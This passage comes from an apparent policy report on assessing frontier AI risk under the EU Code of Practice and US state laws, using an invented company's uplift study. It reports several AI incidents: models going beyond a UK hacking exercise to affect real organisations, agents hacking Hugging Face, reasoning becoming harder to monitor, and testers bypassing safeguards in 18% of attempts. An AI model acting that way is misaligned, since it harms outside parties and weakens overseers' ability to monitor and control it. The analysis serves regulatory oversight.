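- 10% for missed capabilities, because people in a pilot did that much better after a day's training in using the model;
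- 5% for improvements it expects in the next six months, such as new tools;
- 4% for failing safeguards, in the version that has them.

The 4% comes from red-teaming, in which testers got past the safeguards in 18% of attempts. If 18% of novices had help from the unprotected model and the others did not, the average ratio would be 0.18 × 1.35 + 0.82 × 1.10, or 1.145, about 4% above 1.10.

With these allowances, the upper limit for the unprotected model rises to 1.93 × 1.10 × 1.05, or about 2.2. Aldermoor has to treat that version as if it had reached the tier. The upper limit for the protected version is 1.61 × 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.04, or about 1.9, and Aldermoor decides to release it. The file then looks like this:

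| Entry | What Aldermoor writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help novices complete dangerous laboratory work? |
| Governing terms | At least state of the art for the evaluation; appropriate for the tier and the margin |
| Alternatives considered | Question set (could not settle the question); graded planning task for €60,000 (would not test hands-on work); study with 1,200 people (narrower interval, but eight months) |
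| What others do | Of eight providers, six publish results from question sets, one describes an uplift study and one is unknown |
| Literature search | Dated, with the strongest published design and each departure from it |
| Result | 1.10 with safeguards (0.75 to 1.61); 1.35 without (0.94 to 1.93) |
| Risk tier | Begins at a ratio of 2; a higher tier, not yet reached, begins at 5 |
| Safety margin | Raises the upper limit from 1.61 to about 1.9 |
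| Decision | Release with safeguards only |
| The conclusion fails if | Testers get past the safeguards in more than a third of attempts, a bypass that novices can copy becomes public, or a new tool or study shows that the allowances are too small |

The figure of a third follows from the margin. The upper limit stays below 2 as long as the allowance for failing safeguards is under about 7.6%, and the allowance reaches that level when testers succeed in 33% of attempts. Aldermoor can therefore check the condition each month with a red-team exercise, which costs far less than another uplift study.

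The number of competitors matters little for the evaluation, which has to be at least state of the art. It would matter more for the size of the margin, where best practice can be enough.

The tier is the weakest part. If Aldermoor had set it at a ratio of 1.5, the protected version would have failed on the same evidence, even before adding a margin. The study cannot show whether a doubling is the right limit. Aldermoor needs to connect that number to a risk model and state how much risk it has decided to accept.

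### How files go wrong

The most basic mistake in justifying a method is to cite common practice where the Code requires the state of the art. If Aldermoor had stopped at the question set, it could have argued persuasively that six providers do the same, without showing that the method was state of the art. A reviewer should first check which term governs the step, then look for a dated literature search. If all the evidence in a file is about competitors and none is about research, the provider has probably justified its method against the wrong standard.

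A good method that a provider has run badly is harder to spot. Suppose Aldermoor had recruited 50 people per group instead of 200 and found the same success rates. The ratio for the protected model would still be 1.10, but the interval would stretch from 0.51 to 2.36. Aldermoor could truthfully report an uplift study with "no significant difference", although its data would be compatible with more than a doubling of the success rate. A reviewer would notice if the file gave no interval, or if nobody had worked out the number of participants in advance. Other warning signs are a high rate of refusals, testers who had only a few days, and participants who never learned to use the model. The best check is to compare the provider's study with the strongest published one and ask about each difference.

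A convenient comparison group can make almost any model look harmless. If Aldermoor had given the control group last year's model and 25% of them had succeeded, the new unprotected model, at 27%, would have had a ratio of only 1.08 instead of 1.35. Small increases also compound, so four generations that each raise success by a fifth will together double it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A provider can legitimately compare a model with its predecessor to show that it is similarly safe, but the predecessor must then qualify as a safe reference model. A reviewer can check how much the choice of comparison group matters by asking for the result against people who have no model. Counts of companies can be abused in the same way.

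### Value judgements that look like measurements

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refuses during a capability test, the testers cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling to help. In its safety report for Astra, OpenAI counted these refusals as successes at the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes this as a choice about which error to prefer, because it risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing any. She considers the choice defensible and partly disclosed, but objects that the report does not distinguish it from a technical choice.

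The choice of how to score refusals can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and 62.5% if testers exclude them. If a risk tier begins at 60%, this choice determines whether the model reaches it.

OpenAI's choice is the cautious one for a safety decision, but it makes two models harder to compare, because a new version that refuses more often will score higher even if it knows no more. Providers can greatly reduce the need to judge how refusals should count by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

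The same remedy would not work for another of Martino Lena's examples. According to the same report, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Even if better tests measured this loss more precisely, they could not establish how much of it the public should tolerate.

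Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would state what they chose at each step and on what principle, but the list would not tell them what to choose. The Office could then compare providers, identify those that regularly differ from the rest, and challenge their reasons. She wants the list in the next revision of the Code and thinks a first version could draw on existing public documents.

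There are good arguments against the list. Measure 10.1 already covers key decisions, and providers must already justify their criteria for accepting risk in the Framework, so the list could duplicate paperwork. Providers might also write boilerplate for every entry and ignore choices that aren't on the list. It is also hard to decide what belongs on it. A 95% confidence level is a statistical convention, but it reflects a view about how often it is acceptable to be wrong. A list that included every such choice would be too long for the AI Office to use.

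A shorter version of the proposal is still attractive because Measure 10.1 does not make different companies' records comparable. The Office could limit the list to choices that would change a release decision, such as how refusals are scored, where a tier is set and how large a margin is. Without waiting for the Office, a provider can report its result under each reasonable choice, as in the example with 70%, 50% and 62.5%, and explain which one it used for the decision.

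### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Those powers are in four articles of the AI Act:

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
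| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk needs serious concerns from an evaluation |
| 101 | Impose fines | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

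The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% figure sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million.

The justification file can also help a provider defend itself against a finding of negligence. If its method turns out to be inadequate, the provider is in a much better position if it can show that it searched the literature and had sensible reasons for its choice at the time. But a provider can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, so embellishing the file can be worse than submitting one with little detail. Refusing to answer is also punishable on its own, according to *The EU can now inspect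 AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission normally has to prove a breach, but the Court of Justice's reasoning in the Bulgarian data breach case gives providers another reason to have their evidence ready.

If a provider in dialogue with the Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of these commitments and any the provider has made under a code of practice.

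Recall is the most severe measure. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised this option publicly in connection with specific incidents. Recalling a model has little effect once people have downloaded it, so the measure works better for models that a company runs on its own servers than for those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public.

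### Who does the reviewing

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had over 140 staff, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. The difference between 36 and "more than 40" may be due to the dates of the counts or the types of contract.

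More people are coming, though perhaps not as soon as some headlines suggested. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people. These are probably the roughly 40 posts that Politis expects to become available during 2027. Both units together would then have about 110 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

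A few dozen specialists cannot repeat the main tests for every major release. They can read the files, check the arithmetic and pick a few claims to test. This favours providers that write clearly, and perhaps also those that write persuasively. One way to reduce that advantage is to pick some of the claims at random, so that the quality of the writing does not influence those choices.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Some could come from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two years in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas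 Moës as vice-chair. The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

In addition to receiving companies' submissions, the Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers and another for businesses that build on their models. An employee who knows that a company wrote its justification after the event could report it through the first channel. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

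### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on or very close to 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to that Monday. This fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an article of 26 August in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Some press reports give a later date because they describe when the Commission confirmed the requests, which it did on 1 September according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

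Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv specifies that the questions to more than 30 companies were about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. The two reports are compatible, but they do not show that the Commission questioned 30 companies about systemic risk. The Commission did not name any recipients. Virkkunen said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, so the lack of a request would not mean that a company's methods were satisfactory.

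Providers can use the Commission's safety questions to decide which records to keep. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. To prepare for the question about recommendations, a provider that receives an external evaluator's report should record which suggestions it followed and why it rejected the others.

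It is not public whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients in August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had asked for information after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. A provider should therefore not assume that its published safety report will answer a formal request.

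In its further questions to both companies in November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had described for Astra.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The two provisions could be reconciled if a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, but its assessment must then also cover what happened during development. That reading would leave a model that never reaches the market outside the Act, even if its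 tests were dangerous. Signatories of the Code would find it harder to argue that testing is excluded, since recital (a) of the Code includes development before release in the period that they should assess.

The requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission can close them without opening a formal investigation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a fine, a corrective measure or a finding that any provider's method was inappropriate.

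## Keeping the assessment current as practice changes

Aldermoor, the invented company from the previous section, released its model because an uplift study estimated that the risk was just below the company's limit. That decision may have been right at the time. A few months later, someone may publish a better test, a rival may drop a safeguard, or a model may do something nobody had tested for. The Code sets deadlines for updating an assessment, but it does not specify how far the standard itself can rise or fall in the meantime.

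### The date that counts

Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a single date for judging a method. The best candidate is the day the provider places the model on the market, because it must finish the full assessment by then. A provider does not breach the Code by failing to use a method that appeared a week after release. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the British product liability case, where the relevant knowledge was what existed when the product went into circulation. But a provider can still breach the Code later if the evidence changes and it does not update its assessment.

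The date is harder to apply to long studies. The Active Site laboratory trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication. If a better design had appeared in the sixth month, a provider running such a trial would probably not have had to start again, because recital (c) does not require providers to repeat work that is still appropriate. The provider would have to check whether the new design exposed a flaw in its own trial and, if so, run a supplementary test or widen its safety margin.

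Samwald and colleagues set out the occasions for new work in several different measures:

| Occasion | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a model on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release, though the AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one |
| A deliberate change that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | New full assessment and updated Model Report | Before the change reaches the market |
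| Other evidence that undermines those reasons | The same | Within a reasonable time of learning about it |
| Six months since the last report on one of the provider's most capable models | The same | Every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is similarly safe for every risk |
| Grounds to doubt the Framework, or whether the company follows it | Framework assessment | When the grounds arise, and at least every 12 months after release |
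| A safe reference model loses its status | Find another, or do the work that the provider had skipped | Six months |

In the 12-month Framework assessment, the company checks whether its processes suit its models, including those it expects to develop over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed its own rules. It then updates the Framework without undue delay and records what it changed and why.

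The 12 months start when "the model" is placed on the market, but if a company has several models, it is unclear which one counts. If every release restarted the 12 months, a company that released a model every four months would never have to do the assessment. Counting from the earliest release avoids this.

A better test can also be a reason to update a Model Report. The Code includes developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" among its examples of when a provider has reason to think its justification has been materially undermined. A better test therefore probably requires an update only if it could change the conclusion. For example, a new biology test would not require an update for a model that fails basic biology questions.

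Aldermoor added 10% to its result for capabilities that its study might have missed, which brought the upper limit to about 1.9, just under its risk tier at 2. If a new study finds that the allowance should be 25%, the upper limit becomes 1.61 × 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.04, or about 2.2. Any allowance above roughly 14% would push the upper limit past the tier. Aldermoor would then have to reduce the risk, for example by restricting access, even though its original assessment was sound.

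The six months for replacing a safe reference model give the provider time to do work it had skipped, such as external evaluation, but do not allow it to tolerate a known danger in the meantime. If the reference model lost its status because someone found a serious risk in it, and the newer model probably has the same risk, the ordinary duty to act on unacceptable risks applies at once.

### Whether the standard has to keep rising

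Read literally, the Code's definition of the state of the art raises the standard each time providers meet it. Once they all accept the most advanced method as best practice, they need a better one.

A small model shows where this leads. Suppose each new test finds half of the dangerous capability that the previous one missed, and costs twice as much. The figures are invented:

| Test | Share of dangerous capability it brings out | Cost | Extra cost per percentage point gained |
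|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | €1 million | |
| Second | 80% | €2 million | €50,000 |
| Third | 90% | €4 million | €200,000 |
| Fourth | 95% | €8 million | €800,000 |
| Fifth | 97.5% | €16 million | €3.2 million |

The cost of each additional percentage point quadruples at every step. On a literal reading, nothing limits how far that cost can rise, even if nobody has invented a sixth test.

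The literal reading also gives providers a bad incentive. A method stays ahead of best practice only until providers generally accept it as best. A company already using the fifth test would therefore gain by persuading its rivals not to endorse it.

"State of the art" is better read as the best method available. On this reading, the requirement rises only when research produces a better method, and providers that have adopted the fifth test can keep using it until then. The words "beyond best practice" still add a requirement whenever practice lags behind research, as it does with uplift studies, so they are not redundant.

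Proportionality also limits how far a provider must go in adopting better tests. Suppose a risk tier begins at 60 on some scale, and the second test, which brings out at least 80% of a model's capability, gives a score of 40. The true level is then at most 50, so the third test could not change the decision. If the score were 50, the true level could be as high as 62.5, and the third test would be worth running. Proportionality does not change the requirement to be "at least state-of-the-art", but it would be a strong defence if the Commission tried to penalise a provider for skipping a test that could not have changed the decision.

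Best practice can also become more demanding, even if the term is not read literally. If most providers come to accept a wider safety margin as best, a company with a narrow one falls below best practice even if its own methods have not changed. This is a disadvantage for pioneers, since a company that voluntarily does more may help turn its choice into an obligation.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Competition can also lower the standard. Several Frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards in response to its competitors. The reasoning is that if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm.

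The three best-known developers had all written some version of this into their policies by spring 2025:

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful increase in overall risk; a public announcement; safeguards that remain stronger than the other developer's |
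| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None as specific as OpenAI's |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited, but it would still allow a large drop. Suppose safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests at one company, 90% at another and 50% at a third. The first two could weaken their safeguards to just above 50% and still be more protective than the third. They would then have to rely on the condition about overall risk, which is much harder to measure. The clause also needs an end date, because the third company might later fix its model while the others keep their weaker safeguards.

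It is doubtful whether a signatory may use such a clause. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. A company could argue that harm which would have happened anyway does not stem from its model. The Code supports such comparisons in places, for instance by exempting a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. But the Code states that exemption explicitly and has no similar one for safety mitigations. If every company attributed the background risk to the others, each could find its own contribution acceptable even when the total risk was unacceptable.

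At the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office took the position that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards", according to its report of the meeting as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. CADE gives a similar account. The Office therefore did not reject the clauses outright, but it rejected a competitor's release as sufficient reason to invoke them.

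Uuk's summary does not specify the safeguards. Sensible ones would include tests showing that the rival model is as dangerous, a decision by people who are not responsible for sales, notice to the AI Office before the change, and a date on which the relaxation ends. A company with none of these in its Framework would find it hard to show that its clause meets the Office's position.

### What the leading companies loosened and tightened

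OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories in April 2025, and that September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same risk. This difference matters less under the Code, because signatories must assess harmful manipulation whatever their own policies cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) has changed particularly often. In February 2026 the company weakened its promise to pause, and three further versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to redaction and review. A new threshold may be stricter, looser or just clearer, so a reviewer has to compare the old and new texts. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a marked-up copy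 with each version.

Anthropic later became more cautious in practice. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. In October he had defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

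Within ten months, Anthropic weakened its written promise to pause and then paused. For judging best practice, the pause is useful evidence that a leading provider considers pausing a reasonable way to manage risk. It does not show that other providers agree, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

### The decision not to send Mythos 5.1 to British testers

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, although American organisations had access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays the Financial Times' report and notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

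In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) quotes Anthropic's public explanation that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. This does not directly explain why a government tester could not have the model. The United States had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, which may have made the company careful.

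Politico later reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold newer models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official said that this order of testing was the policy for every new frontier model. The policy may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out, so the policy was either new or applied unevenly.

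The Code requires qualified independent external evaluators, who can be American, and does not require testing by the British institute. If nobody in the EU could get Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may not yet have placed it on the EU market. In that case, the duty to complete an external evaluation before placing it there would arise only once European partners got access. A request from the White House would not then excuse the company from finding an evaluator, because the Code's exception covers only providers that searched early and found nobody qualified.

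### Whether a practice survives when leading providers drop it

Best practice depends on acceptance, not use, so a practice does not lose its status as soon as companies stop using it. The reason they stopped matters more. If providers drop a test because it no longer suits current models, they no longer accept it as best, but they may still think it is the best method if they drop it because it is expensive, a rival did so or a government asked them to.

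Pre-release testing by outsiders is one practice that has survived. Martino Lena points out that Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators only days after the news about Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call, which promises outside testing. A provider therefore could not cite the events of September to show that the industry had given up on external evaluation.

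Unilateral promises to pause are in a weaker position. Each year that no company defends one, it becomes harder to show that providers still accept such promises as best practice. After two or three years, any claim that they do would rest on old documents.

Even if a practice loses its status, a weaker replacement must still be suitable for the decision, and at many steps it must be at least state of the art.

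### How incidents changed what counts as adequate

In 2026, several models under test acted on real outside systems. In the best-documented case, the UK AI Security Institute gave models a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had enabled internet access, which was standard in these tests at the time, and had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

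The institute reviewed 122 runs across several models and found such actions in ten of them. It counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It found no evidence of real-world harm and acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's models had also carried out attacks during the company's own tests, and OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

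The clearest change in testing is that the institute no longer enables internet access as standard. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents, as SC Media reports in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* also lists isolating models during training and evaluation as a safeguard. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their practices, and the answers are not public.

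Testing a model with open internet access was standard practice in June but hard to defend by September, when a provider that copied it would have ignored the most relevant evidence available. However, the Code requires evaluations to match how people will use the model, including its access to tools, and many users will let it browse the web. A realistic imitation of the internet might let testers disconnect the model while still matching real use. Without one, the provider should treat the missing access as an additional uncertainty and should not compare the results directly with older ones.

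The incidents also affect how many times a test should be repeated. They occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. At that rate, a tester who did only five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing unusual, while 20 runs would reduce that chance to less than 1%. The 21% rate applies only to this exercise and set-up.

These events can also give other companies a reason to update their Model Reports. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can count even if it involved only "a similar model", meaning one with comparable capabilities and tendencies. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not, so an event can count without proven harm. A provider normally has five days to send the AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

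### Ways to steady a moving standard

Officials could publish dated reference documents that describe which methods were accepted, and which were at the forefront, on a given day. This would save providers from each doing the same survey, and a provider could rely on the edition in force when it chose its method. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is an early example, and EU pollution law has used such documents for decades. But the Commitment 8 report concerns company organisation, which changes slowly. A document on cyber testing, where methods change faster, might have recommended internet access if it had been published in June 2026.

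Fixed minimums, such as the five random samples a Model Report must include from each relevant evaluation, do not fall when companies become less careful, and officials can check them easily. They suit requirements that go out of date slowly, such as testers' time and access or the number of samples, but are much less suitable for test content. Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target for regulators because the technology moves so fast.

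Grace periods would protect a provider that is halfway through an eight-month trial when a better design appears. The AI Office gave signatories a year of leniency, which ended in August 2026, and Mätzler, who represents providers, describes the Office's approach then as very cooperative. But a six-month grace period could cover several models, given that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. It would be safer to grant a grace period only for a particular study that has already begun, and never for a risk that the provider already knows to be unacceptable.

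A rule against falling back would forbid a provider to weaken a safeguard, tier or margin unless it showed that the replacement was at least as safe. The Code provides part of what this rule would need, because signatories must explain each change to their Frameworks in a changelog. The rule would directly address companies loosening their standards together, and providers could almost never use marginal-risk clauses. Its main weakness is that companies might promise less at the start because promises would be hard to withdraw. It would also have to let testers drop a harmful practice quickly, as the UK institute did with internet access. The rule would be most useful for tiers and margins, where the state of the art gives the least protection.

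Making these remedies binding would probably require a revision of the Code. The Safety and Security chapter has no revision clause, but Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews as appropriate. With up to two years between reviews, the first should come by July 2027. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft or a timetable.

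A revision could correct the puzzling definition of the state of the art, and it would give civil society and researchers the say they lack in the Signatory Taskforce. It would also reopen every compromise in the text, now that companies know much better which commitments are expensive. The first Code took a year to write. Because the Code is voluntary, a company that disliked a stricter version could refuse to sign it and show compliance with the Act in other ways.

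## The corresponding tests in United States law

A company that refused to sign a stricter Code would still be subject to American laws that refer to accepted practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate industry best practices into it. Unlike the Code, neither law requires developers' methods to reach a certain level.

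### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

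Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California.

The statute also covers a narrower range of risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer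 or user.

### What "industry-consensus best practices" demands

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

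SB 53 does not define the phrase. In technical standardisation, "consensus" usually means general agreement without sustained opposition, not unanimity. One of the legislature's findings fits this meaning. It describes published safety frameworks as an industry best practice that "the major artificial intelligence developers" had already established, but notes that not all developers reported consistently. A practice can therefore presumably qualify even if some companies don't follow it.

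"Industry" is broader than the group in the Code's definition, which includes only providers of models with systemic risk. "Industry" could also include cloud companies, chip makers or independent evaluators. To meet the Code's definition, a method must also be accepted by providers as the best one, whereas a California court might be satisfied that the industry generally recommends it. A count of AI companies is useful evidence under both laws, but it may have to cover a different group for each.

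The larger difference is that a method falling short of best practice is normally not appropriate under the Code, whereas SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it approaches incorporating best practices, not to match them. Another part of the statute supports this reading, since it says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make the disclosures in their model reports consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices. The legislature therefore considered best practice as a standard for those disclosures and chose to make it optional.

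A one-sentence statement that a developer incorporates no outside standards may not satisfy the duty, even if it literally describes the developer's approach. The word "incorporating" seems to imply that there is something to incorporate, and the statute directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, one of which is transparency. A developer would be safer naming in its framework the standards and practices it considered, showing where it adopted them, and explaining why it rejected the others. The candidates include the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, and the Frontier Model Forum's reports.

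This description is enforceable because SB 53 requires the company to "comply with" it. Suppose Aldermoor, the invented company from earlier, publishes a promise to run an uplift study before every major release. If it then releases a model after running only a question set, it has broken SB 53, even if no other company runs uplift studies. If it had promised only to "consider suitable tests", the same release would probably be lawful, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep frameworks vague.

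Commentators disagree about whether such a law is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to set formal standards based on industry best practices, including minimum safety measures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against a fixed list of tests, but a weaker one against any minimum, because a minimum can be set without prescribing the test, as the Code does.

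### Penalties and a first lawsuit

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

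According to Duball, a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, and the plaintiffs invoke SB 53 to argue that the hack's autonomous nature is not a sufficient defence. They cannot collect SB 53's penalties, so the statute can at most support claims they bring under other laws. Following a published framework would not protect a company from such claims, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, and in negligence cases American courts treat industry custom as evidence but not as the final test.

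The state has not yet published official figures on how the law is working. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees.

### New York's RAISE Act after the amendments

New York first passed a much stricter bill. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (November 2025), it required "reasonable" safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. This would have set a standard for providers to meet, and a court could have used industry practice to decide what was reasonable. The December 2025 version also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

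Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that month but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one modelled on California's law. The amended act, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the ban on unreasonable risk and the audit, and uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue and its definition of catastrophic risk.

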